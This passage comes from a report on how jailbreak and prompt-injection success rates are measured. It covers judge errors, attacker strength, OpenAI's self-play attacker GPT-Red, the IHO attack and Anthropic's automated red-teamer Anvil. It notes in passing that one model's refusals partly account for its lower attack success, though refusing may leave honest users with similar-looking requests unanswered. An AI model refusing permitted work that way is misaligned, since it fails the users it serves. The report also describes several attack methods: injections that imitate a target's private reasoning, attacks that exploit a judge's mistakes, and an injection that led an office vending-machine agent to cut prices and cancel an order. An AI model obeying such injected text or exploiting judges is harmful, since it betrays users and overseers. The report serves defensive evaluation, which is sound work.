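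*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several positive verdicts per goal instead of stopping at the first. This helps only if testers compare the count with the number of false positives they would expect. A judge with a 1% false positive rate will give about two false positives in 200 attempts at a goal that no attack can achieve, so two positives mean very little, but twelve would be very hard to explain by independent errors.

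### Attacks that exploit the judge

An attacker that receives the judge's verdicts, as PAIR does, can move towards the judge's mistakes instead of only hitting them by chance. It keeps only what scores well, and a reply wrongly scored 1 has the same effect on the search as a real jailbreak. If the target is hard to break and the judge is easy to fool, the search will tend to find ways of fooling the judge, even if nobody intended it to. The FPR that testers measured on ordinary replies will then no longer apply.

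An almost empty reply can fool a judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested general-purpose models as graders of answers to questions and found that GPT-4o accepted replies containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time. Grading answers is a different task from judging jailbreaks, but an attacker that searched against such a grader could end up collecting punctuation-only replies instead of successful jailbreaks.

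*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes one attack, GCG-REINFORCE, that uses a judge's scores directly to choose its next string of characters. On replies that this attack drew from Llama 3.1 8B, a separate judge, JailJudge, did slightly worse than chance, scoring a harmful reply above a harmless one only 48% of the time. The researchers also found that, for several of the attacks, human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the search went on.

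The simplest remedy is a second judge that is not used in the search. Franco's study used a fast scorer to guide the attacks, then sent every apparent success to a separate panel. When PAIR attacked Claude Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes the scorer had flagged. The scorer alone would have given a success rate of about 49%, instead of the 7.7% Franco reports. For tree search against Claude Fable 5.1, the panel confirmed 93.8%, so a correction based on one target and attack would have been badly wrong for another.

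A panel that sees only flagged replies can remove false successes but can't find real successes that the scorer missed. Testers could estimate how many it missed by also sending the panel a random sample of the replies it rejected. Judges on a panel can also make the same mistake. On some goals in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

Fresh replays are another check, with the second judge scoring the new replies. Suppose a real jailbreak works on 30% of replays, about the average that Hughes and colleagues found for text, and a harmless reply fools the judge 1% of the time. If testers require at least two successes in ten replays, they keep 85% of the real jailbreaks and only 0.4% of the false ones. (A judge that misreads the same kind of reply every time will pass this test too, so replays catch only errors that vary.)

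The remaining option is to read the replies. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) suggest that anyone proposing a new attack or defence should check about 100 verdicts by hand, since a new method can produce replies unlike anything the judge has seen before. A hundred checks are enough to expose a judge that is often wrong, but not to show that the FPR is below one in 3,900. For long searches, testers should therefore read the claimed successes, starting with goals that have only one claimed success.

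### Changing only the judge

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, kept the attacks and replies the same and changed the judge. They used Garak, a popular open-source program that runs ready-made attacks on a model, to collect about 23,000 replies from three targets across 25 categories of attack. They then compared the verdicts of Garak's own checks, most of which are programmatic, with those of Grok 4.1, a language model given a general rubric.

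Grok and Garak's checks disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. To find out which was right, the researchers used another model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. Grok agreed with the verifier 89% of the time, and Garak's checks agreed 72% of the time. In one category, Garak's check agreed with the verifier on only 2% of replies. But Garak's checks did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories, and replacing all of them with Grok gave slightly lower accuracy than replacing 17.

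Erez and colleagues conclude that reported scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way depending on the judge. This figure applies to single categories, not to a model's overall score. A category's measured ASR of 40% could then be anywhere from 7% to 73%. The margin is a worst case, because they calculate it as the share of replies on which Grok and the verifier disagreed. The two judges' rates would differ by that much only if every disagreement went in the same direction. The verifier also makes mistakes. It agreed with the paper's first author on 93% of 200 replies, with 10 false positives and 4 false negatives.

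Franco's study shows how the choice of judge can affect a ranking of current models. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, with an uncensored open-weight model as the attacker. The first version, in June 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and counted an attack as successful when two of three judges agreed. One judge confirmed at least 99% of the cases it was given, so in practice one vote from either of the others was enough. A later revision added Fable 5.1 and required agreement from four of five judges, each from a different company. With the same number of attempts, confirmed successes fell from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5.

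The five new judges also differed in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the flagged replies, while the other four confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. Because Franco kept every vote, the study can report results under different rules. These are the rates for the two types of attack that all three models faced, tree search and a single persuasive rewording:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
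|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, so its lead doesn't depend on how strict the panel is. The order of the other two does: Opus 4.8 looks weakest if one vote is enough, and Fable 5.1 looks weakest if three or more must agree. (Each rate is a share of attacks, with two attacks per request, so it isn't the share of requests that at least one attack broke.)

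Some of Fable 5's lead comes from not answering. It replied to 56.1% of the attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among the attacks that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates against all three: 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The rates for persuasive rewording still differed widely, at 0.7%, 3.1% and 9.5%. Franco therefore treats much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search as a difference in refusal rates. Refusing still helps against an adversary, who gains nothing from an empty reply, but it may also leave honest users with similar-looking requests unanswered. The attacks that Fable 5 answered may also not be the same ones that Opus 4.8 answered, so the success rates among answered attacks may compare the models on different attacks.

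The study has two other weaknesses. Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts against human verdicts at scale. Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacking model than the other two did, which could account for some of its higher rates.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two tests. Conceptual coherence requires that the tests estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and measurement validity requires that each test measure what it is supposed to.

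Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of an incoherent comparison, in which one attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31% on the same model. The first attack was credited with reaching a goal if the best of 392 replies was harmful, whereas GCG got one reply per goal. The comparison would have been unfair even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent another study's requests to Llama 2 7B unchanged, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. This produced an attack success rate of 83%, compared with 88% for the best of that study's 17 jailbreaks, which was scored by a slightly different judge. Much of the success credited to clever attacks could therefore have come from repeated attempts.

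ASR can be an invalid measure if some of the requests used as attack goals aren't actually forbidden. One set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly fine in two. Helpful answers to acceptable requests raise a model's ASR.

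It can also fail because of the judge, even when both tests use the same one. In a worked example, two targets each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each:

| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
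| Target B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The paper recommends reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack, because an overall accuracy figure would hide differences among them. For example, researchers attacking Claude 2.1 noticed that judges often mistook its particular way of refusing for compliance, which rarely happened with other models.

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.27 million replies and found that their attack success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points on individual attacks and 24 on individual models. They also reanalyzed a comparison between two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. According to an automated judge, o1 resisted about 88% of the requests and Claude 79%. If the models were equally robust, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Human checking changed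 the figures to 92% and 90%, a gap that would arise by chance 38% of the time. The judge had made more mistakes on Claude's replies, and the statistical test had not accounted for them.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Jailbreak test sets usually have 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use only part of one, sometimes as few as 40. If an attacker reaches 75 of 150 goals, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Small technical choices also affect the measured rate. Beyer and colleagues measured success rates from 71% to 85% for the same attack on the same model by changing details such as how they formatted the conversation. A competent researcher might have chosen any of the settings they tried.

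Small test sets let researchers with little computing power try ideas quickly, and they are good enough to detect a large effect. An attack that reaches 48 of 50 goals clearly works. But 50 goals are unreliable for ranking two models that score a few points apart. Running both models on the same goals and comparing the results goal by goal can help, because neither model can score better by getting easier goals, but it doesn't correct for a judge that favors one of the models.

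### Severity instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no verdict scores a rude joke the same as a working cyberweapon. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft of a scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a cybersecurity jailbreak is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the scale is modeled on CVSS, the standard system for scoring flaws in ordinary software.

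The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score the jailbreak on four axes and add the scores. Two of the axes, ease of weaponization and discoverability, came up earlier with the cost of building an attacker. The other two are capability gain, which is how far the output takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, and breadth, which is how many different tasks the same technique works on.

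If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 and the process ends. Otherwise, the total gives a provisional level, which raters may raise if they think it understates the danger but may never lower.

This scale directly addresses whether the content would help an adversary. If a jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the ones that work, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021, to illustrate the comparison with existing tools. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same output today would score zero because every security scanner already detects it.

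So the severity of a jailbreak can fall without any change to the model, which makes the scale hard to use for tracking a model's resistance over time. Testers would have to rate old and new results using the same date as the baseline. The ratings also need expert judgment about what attackers can already do, and experts will disagree, as they did about Fable 5. An automated judge could apply the rubric to thousands of replies, but it would reintroduce all the errors described above, with more chances for error because it would choose among five ratings instead of two.

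Adding the axes loses information as well. A powerful technique that is hard to find can get the same total as a weaker one that anybody can look up, and a developer might respond to them very differently. Averaging the levels doesn't make sense either, because several jailbreaks at CJS-1 aren't equivalent to one at CJS-4. The rule that raters may only raise a level is cautious, but it biases the ratings upwards.

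The scale rates a technique, whereas an ASR measures the share of goals on which an attack succeeds, so neither can replace the other. Testers could combine them by reporting the ASR at each level of severity. For example, a developer might report that attacks reached at least CJS-1 on 12% of goals, at least CJS-2 on 3%, and never went higher. Readers who care only about serious harm could then use the 3% figure, and a disagreement over the threshold for success would no longer change the whole result.

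## How the strength of the attacking model shapes the result

An attack success rate depends on both the attacker and the target, just as a chess player who wins 90% of their games may be strong or may have weak opponents. In the original tests of PAIR, changing the attacking model while keeping the same target lowered the success rate from 88% to as low as 69%. Those tests covered only three attackers, but later researchers have repeated the experiment on a much larger scale.

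### Six hundred pairs

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. The attackers were open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families. The 29 targets also included leading closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law.

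Safety-trained models usually refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first removed this behavior from the attackers by training them on about 1,500 examples of harmful material. The training changed the attackers' exam scores by at most 4 percentage points.

Each attacker ran up to four kinds of attack on 50 harmful requests, with about 25 attempts per request. The attacks were PAIR; TAP, the tree search; PAP, which rewrites the request using persuasion techniques; and Crescendo, which leads up to the request gradually over a conversation. A judge that played no part in the attacks scored every reply. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept the result of the attack that worked best.

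More capable models were better attackers. Their average success across all targets rose roughly linearly with their exam scores, with a rank correlation above 0.84 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). More capable models were also harder targets. The highest success rate against targets fell slowly as their exam scores approached the best attacker's score of about 62%, then quickly once they passed it.

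Attackers' success also correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering. This may be because persuading a model takes some of the same skills as persuading a person. But capable models do well in almost every subject, so these correlations can't show which skill matters.

The experiment may exaggerate how much capability matters. Attackers had to write their messages in a fixed format, and Panfilov and colleagues counted badly formatted messages as failed attempts, so some weak models may have scored low because they couldn't follow the format. To save money, the researchers also ran only two of the four attacks, PAIR and TAP, against the closed targets, which included the most capable ones. This may have lowered the best scores against those targets, because the omitted attacks, PAP and Crescendo, did relatively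 well against better-protected targets.

### A curve for the capability gap

If better attackers succeed more and better targets resist more, the difference between them should predict the success rate. Panfilov and colleagues measure this difference with the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

capability gap = logit(attacker's exam score) − logit(target's exam score)

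The gap is positive if the attacker is more capable and negative if the target is. The researchers fitted a straight line for each target, and the median line was:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

When the two models have the same exam score, the gap is zero and the predicted attack success rate (ASR) is 31%. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%, the gap is 0.98 and the predicted ASR is 71%. If the scores are swapped, the predicted ASR is 8%.

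To test this approach, the researchers fitted a curve to the Qwen2.5 family alone and used it to predict the results for closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. The predictions were close, but those targets were all more capable than every attacker, so the test covers only negative gaps.

Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, even against far more capable attackers. Llama 2 models are known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained to resist attacks. Safety training can therefore matter more than capability, although later Llama models followed the general trend.

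The numbers in the formula also depend on the attack method and the harmful requests used. TAP's curve was higher than those of the other attacks over most gaps. When Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR on a different list of harmful requests, every attacker did better and the curves became steeper. The general shape stayed the same, but a developer can't apply this study's values of 1.73 and −0.79 to another test.

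The formula becomes unstable when the target's exam score is close to 100%. A rise in the score from 50% to 51% lowers the predicted odds of a successful attack by about 7%, but a rise from 97% to 98% halves them. A few badly worded questions could cause a one-point difference.

An exam score is only an indirect measure of skill at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues note that their formula may fail if somebody trains a weaker model specifically to attack. They still use it to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them, representing a human by an exam score of 89.8%. The forecast depends on people attacking in much the same way as the four automated methods, but people can reuse a trick they learned on one goal on the next.

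### Why a fixed attacker makes new models look safer

Suppose a developer's old model scores 60% on the exam and its new one scores 80%. The developer can attack both with an old attacker that scores 60% or a new one that scores 80%. The fitted curve predicts these success rates:

| | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old target | 31% | 71% |
| New target | 8% | 31% |

A developer who keeps using the old attacker will see the attack success rate fall from 31% to 8%. This improvement is real only against adversaries who also keep using the old attacker. An adversary who upgrades will succeed as often against the new model as the old attacker did against the old model. If developers never update the attacker, each more capable model will tend to look safer than the last, even when adversaries keep up.

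Always using the newest attacker can also mislead, by hiding improvement in the target model. A developer who tested the old model with the old attacker and the new model with the new attacker would get an ASR of 31% both times and might conclude that nothing had improved. But with the new attacker, the ASR is 71% against the old model and 31% against the new one. To track progress, developers therefore need to keep their old models and retest them whenever they improve the attacker.

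In the top row of the table, the old target becomes much more vulnerable when a better attacker appears, even though the target is unchanged. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model.

The curve can't show that capability itself makes a model resistant, because more capable models are often newer and their developers may also have trained them better against attacks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), resistance didn't simply follow capability across three related models tested on a set of known prompt injections. Sol, the most capable, resisted 91.0% of them, while the cheaper Terra resisted 94.6% and the cheapest, Luna, 89.7%.

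### Attackers that are weaker than they could be

A capable model can still make a poor attacker if the testers set it up badly. Researchers call a model under-elicited when a test doesn't bring out its full ability. The attack success rate (ASR) is then still a lower bound on the target's vulnerability, but a looser one than a better setup could have produced with the same model.

An attacking model can be weak because it refuses to write attacks, but removing its refusals can create new problems. After their first round of training, some of the attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a message to make the target answer it. The researchers fixed this by training on 1,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following. Some of the smallest models still wrote incoherent or repetitive text, which would have made them weak attackers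 regardless of what they knew.

An attacker's success also depends on its instructions and search method. With similar numbers of attempts, the same models did better overall when they ran TAP than when they ran PAP or Crescendo. Panfilov and colleagues think Crescendo did so well in its original test because it used GPT-4, which was much more capable than their own attacking models. A published success rate for an attack method therefore partly reflects the model that ran it.

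The attacker may also get poor feedback. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with the same two attacking models and changed only the judge that guided them. The share of requests that succeeded within 25 attempts barely changed. But when they counted only the message that the judge ranked highest, better judges gave higher success rates. Weak feedback would therefore most hinder an attacker that gets only one attempt, such as one that hides an instruction in an email. An attacker with no memory of its failures has a more basic problem, as the 13 successes against none in Jain and colleagues' experiment suggest.

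#### Bugs

Software errors can weaken an attacker without anyone noticing. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a common one in attacks such as GCG, which search for a string of tokens that makes the target comply. An ordinary customer can send only text, which the provider's software splits into tokens. Some strings of tokens can't result from any text, so a customer couldn't use them even if the attack found them.

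Earlier tools checked each attack string by itself, so they missed cases where the end of the user's request and the start of the attack string merge into a single token. Checking the whole conversation caught 2% more unusable strings, and the problem affected 94% of 3,000 runs. Fixing this and other errors in how the tools handled tokens raised the attack success rate by "up to 28%" on some models, with the same attacks, goals and model parameters.

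The paper doesn't specify whether 28% is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. An ASR of 50% would rise to 64% in the first case and 78% in the second. The detailed example is GCG against Llama 2 7B, so the figure doesn't show how much bugs weaken attackers that write ordinary language. But some of the errors could affect any attack on an open-weight model. For instance, tools sometimes used the wrong template to mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, so testers attacked a slightly different target from the one its developer intended.

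#### Better algorithms

Even attacks that work correctly may be far from the best available. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents searched for better attack algorithms under a fixed computation budget and found some that beat more than 30 earlier methods. Against one safeguard model, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 dangerous requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier one. The agents mostly combined and tuned published ideas, so the earlier results were low partly because nobody had tuned the attacks properly. These algorithms need access to the target's parameters, which an outsider attacking a closed model doesn't have.

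### GPT-Red, a model trained to attack

Most attackers described so far are general-purpose models instructed to attack. OpenAI instead trained GPT-Red specifically to attack, mainly by finding prompt injections. It started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its recent production models. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run.

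#### What the attacker may do

GPT-Red can change one tool response or a small set of unprotected files that the target will read. For example, it can rewrite one search result, but it can't change the search tool or the user's instructions. It usually has access to the user's latest message and the text it will replace.

GPT-Red also gets a limited number of practice queries. After each one, it sometimes sees everything the target did in response, and often sees the probabilities the target assigned to its tokens. A real outsider would rarely see that much, so GPT-Red's success rate could be higher than that of an equally skilled outsider.

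#### Self-play

OpenAI trained GPT-Red and several targets together, in a process called self-play. Each round goes roughly like this:

1. The training program chooses a task, a target and a goal, such as getting the target to send a secret key to an outside server.
2. GPT-Red tries attacks on the target, reads the results, and submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
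4. The target carries out its task and comes across the attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
5. Training then adjusts both models to make rewarded behavior more likely.

As the targets improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Early in training it wrote simple commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it wrote text that imitated the target's private reasoning, and the target treated that text as its own thoughts.

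When OpenAI trained an attacker against only one target, it often settled on a narrow set of attacks, much as the 2022 attacker kept using the word "invisible". Training against many targets with different weaknesses reduced this problem. In one experiment with nine targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each target's weaknesses. The results also imply that replaying GPT-Red's old attacks on a new model would be a weaker test than letting GPT-Red attack that model directly.

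#### Learning from each query

OpenAI tested whether an attacker does better when it can learn from the result of each query before writing the next, or when it makes the same number of queries independently. The attacker was an internal model without safety refusals, not GPT-Red, and OpenAI did not train it further. Its task was to make the target break an instruction from the system's developer.

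Both versions of the attacker succeeded more often with more queries, but the one that learned from its results did better with the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number increased. An attacker limited to independent attempts would therefore make the target look more resistant than it is, especially when many queries are allowed. The test covered one attacker, one target and one type of goal, so the size of the lead may differ in other settings.

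#### Comparison with GPT-5.5 and human attacks

To compare attackers, OpenAI used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It removed the attacks that human competitors had written and asked the models to write new ones. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without practice, and much better when it could test its attacks on the target first. The attacker and target were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the set-up.

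GPT-Red did better still, even when it made the same number of practice queries as GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. The company notes that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may come up with scenarios and types of attack that it doesn't.

A second comparison used ten tasks in which the attacker had to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak data. None of the tasks had appeared in GPT-Red's training. Both attackers, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, could choose which task to attack next and apply what they had learned from earlier tasks. OpenAI ran each attacker three times and counted its successes against the number of tokens it had used.

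The two attackers made similar progress on the easy tasks, so a test with only those tasks would have shown little difference between them. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. A tester who had only GPT-5.5 could have seen its success curve flatten and concluded that the agent was secure. Ten tasks and three runs are too few to measure the size of GPT-Red's advantage, but the results show that a flat curve can mean that the attacker has reached its limit, even when the agent is still vulnerable.

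GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Using a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The test covered only one system and three goals, but it shows that GPT-Red's skill isn't limited to its training environments.

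### When the attacker has also trained the target

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models more resistant to attack. The company trained GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it. Earlier versions of GPT-Red helped train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the research paper, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement.

According to OpenAI, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are messages to the model that try to override higher-priority instructions, succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is hard to interpret because the model may have become resistant in general, or it may have learned to recognize GPT-Red's style. Resistance to one attack does not always extend to others. For example, extra training made Qwen3-4B-SafeRL more resistant to PAIR but less resistant to GCG.

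#### What OpenAI held out

OpenAI dealt with part of this problem by keeping some attacks and situations out of GPT-5.6's training:

| Kept out of training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, after training on the weaker half | Between just over 50% and 89% resisted, across this row and the next two |
| One dataset from each area, such as web search | |
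| The whole area of agentic coding | |
| The competition scenarios, with GPT-Red writing new attacks | Average success below 4% per attempt |
| Attacks by the human competitors | None succeeded, after a person corrected one scoring mistake |

The first three rows show that the training carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but not completely. In the worst case, almost half of the held-out attacks were still scored as successes. OpenAI warns that ambiguous cases and scoring errors keep some of these figures below 100% for any model, so the true failure rates may be lower.

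The repeated competition is a better test in one respect, because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 instead of reusing old ones. The attack success rate fell with each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. The test excludes the extra safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products, so the complete system should resist attacks better.

But "below 4%" is an average over attempts, while GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the two figures can't be compared. If attempts succeed 4% of the time on average, 50 independent attempts per scenario could break anywhere from 4% to 87% of scenarios, depending on how much the scenarios vary in difficulty.

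The human attacks at least came from a different source, but they are a static set written against earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that a defence can stop almost every attack on an old list and still fail against an attacker that adapts to it.

#### Separating general resistance from a fit to one attacker

All the tests in the first four rows used GPT-Red. OpenAI held out tasks and attacks, but not the attacker. A better test would use an independent attacker that adapts to the target and had no part in its training, preferably with a different underlying model and a different search method.

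Testers would need to run both attackers on the target before and after the training. Suppose the training cuts the original attacker's ASR from 60% to 4%. If the independent attacker's rate also falls, from 50% to 5%, the target has probably become more resistant in general. If it falls only from 50% to 45%, the target has mostly learned to resist the original attacker. Testers need the independent attacker's rate from before the training because an attacker that was always weak would score low afterward whether or not the target had become more resistant.

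Another test is to keep training the original attacker against the finished target. In OpenAI's self-play experiments, the attacker's success fell when the target learned to resist one strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. A test just after the target's last update might therefore measure the ASR when the attacker is weakest. If a little more training brings the ASR back up, the target had mostly learned to resist the attacker's earlier strategies, but its resistance is probably more general if the ASR barely changes after much more training. OpenAI has reported that further self-play produced new attacks that break existing models.

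Testers should also check that the target still does its job. A model that ignores every email will resist instructions hidden in emails, but it will be useless as an assistant. OpenAI rewarded its targets for finishing their tasks and reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer, so the model is less likely to have resisted attacks by ignoring its inputs.

According to OpenAI's system card, the company used more than 700,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best jailbreak succeeded on 10% of a set of cyberattack tasks, but on none of them after OpenAI improved its safeguards.

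The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. Its testers could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its rules. Real attackers couldn't, so they would probably need longer. Even so, the drop from 10% to 0% shows only that OpenAI had blocked one jailbreak.

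### A standard attacker or the strongest one

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) argues that researchers should agree to use the same attacker because the success rate depends so much on which one they use. Researchers who study image classifiers have a standard attack, AutoAttack, which lets them compare defences on equal terms and makes it harder to publish a good score from a badly designed attack. Language models have no equivalent, and the paper proposes Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) as a candidate.

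IHO trains an attacking model in cycles. The attacker writes messages, the target replies, and a judge scores how harmful each reply is. The researchers pair messages that scored high with messages that scored low, and train the attacker to prefer the high-scoring ones. The improved attacker then writes the messages for the next cycle. IHO needs only the target's replies, so it also works on closed models with filters around them.

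The researchers compared IHO with seven other attacks. On 40 goals that IHO hadn't trained on, each attack got 512 replies from the target per goal, apart from a low-budget version of PAIR. These are the results for Llama 3 8B without extra defences and with three different kinds of defensive training:

| Target | Best of the other attacks | IHO |
|---|---|---|
| No extra defence | 72% | 80% |
| Circuit Breakers | 25% | 72% |
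| Latent adversarial training | 38% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 45% | 53% |

Circuit Breakers is the best of the three defences against the older attacks but the worst against IHO. A standard attacker puts every defence on the same scale, but the choice of attacker can reverse their ranking.

This reversal is less certain than it looks because IHO trained on scores from the same judge that measured its success, so it may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When one of the researchers labeled a sample of replies by hand, the estimated success rates fell, especially against Circuit Breakers. IHO still did considerably better than the strongest rival they checked. But if judge errors inflate its results on some defences more than others, a standard based on IHO would underrate those defences relative to the others.

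A standard attacker can also mean two things. Researchers could use one trained copy of IHO on every target, which takes little compute and is easy to repeat. However, a copy trained on a weakly defended model does poorly against a strongly defended one, and a copy trained on a strongly defended model loses some of its success against weaker ones. Alternatively, researchers could use the same procedure to train a new copy on each target. The attackers would then differ, but each would have had the same opportunity to adapt.

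Training an attacker on its actual target isn't always better. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model with a content filter, a copy of the attacker trained on an open Qwen model reached 92.5% of the goals, while one trained on GLM itself reached 85.0%. The researchers suspect that training on Qwen worked better because attacks on it succeeded more often, giving the attacker more successes to learn from.

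The leading closed models are harder to test with any such standard. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during early experiments, although they had a research grant for red-teaming. The researchers decided not to attack Anthropic's models for similar reasons. An outside group would need a provider's cooperation to run the standard attack in full.

Any fixed standard also becomes a weaker test over time, because target models become more capable and developers can train against an attacker that everyone can download. Scores would then improve faster than real resistance. Public lists of attacks already have this problem, although a public attacker that retrains on each target would be harder to prepare for.

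The strongest available attacker gives a tighter lower bound on vulnerability than weaker attackers do. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand attacks designed by AI agents before its claims of robustness are credible. This sets a demanding minimum but doesn't provide a stable scale. The agents improve whenever the models behind them do, and two runs of the same search produced quite different algorithms, so an unchanged defence might pass the test once and fail it months later.

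Strong attacking models are also hard to share. OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that criminals can't use it, but this means outsiders can't repeat the tests or run them on a competitor's model.

Developers can use a public standard attacker to let outsiders compare models from different companies, and the strongest attacker to show how bad the known weaknesses are. Running the strongest attacker on the previous model as well shows whether the new one has improved. A developer who reports either result should name the attacking model, describe its tools and budget, and disclose whether the target trained on its attacks. Without that last disclosure, a reader could wrongly assume that a target that has learned one attacker's methods would resist other attackers too.

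## Comparing automated attackers with human attackers and real misuse

An automated attacker is a good substitute for the people who might misuse a model if it does at least as well as they would at the same cost, finds the strategies they would find, and produces scores that rise and fall with real misuse. In November 2026, Anthropic published evidence on all three criteria for its automated attacker, Anvil.

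Anthropic built Anvil because adversaries can spend months looking for a weakness after a model's release, while the developer has only hours or days to look beforehand. According to 智东西, Anvil runs many separate Claude sessions in parallel against a target model and its classifiers. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages or writing it in a foreign language. Each session then adapts to what the target does.

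### Results against human testers

Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks through a bug bounty. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October. The comparison used eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The method, Anvil, beat the best human entry in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

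The human entries may not have been hard to beat. In one biology bounty, people worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. If that bounty was typical, almost anything Anvil found on the other four questions would have won. The 24 pairs also cover only eight different questions, so a weakness that survived all three generations of classifiers would count as three wins.

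A win here means a higher severity score. When Anthropic published its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, it noted that there was no agreed framework for describing jailbreak severity. The company also set the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded, so the result would be more convincing if an outside panel graded the same entries.

Anvil runs many sessions at once, so elapsed time is a poor measure of its cost. The number of requests is a fairer basis for comparison, and Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average after the same number of requests. But counting requests leaves out the computation Claude uses to write its messages and the value of the participants' time, so Anvil could be cheaper or more expensive per jailbreak.

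Anthropic also found that Anvil's three universal jailbreaks were more severe than the best two from the latest bounty, both on average and in the worst case.

#### Leaks of hidden reasoning

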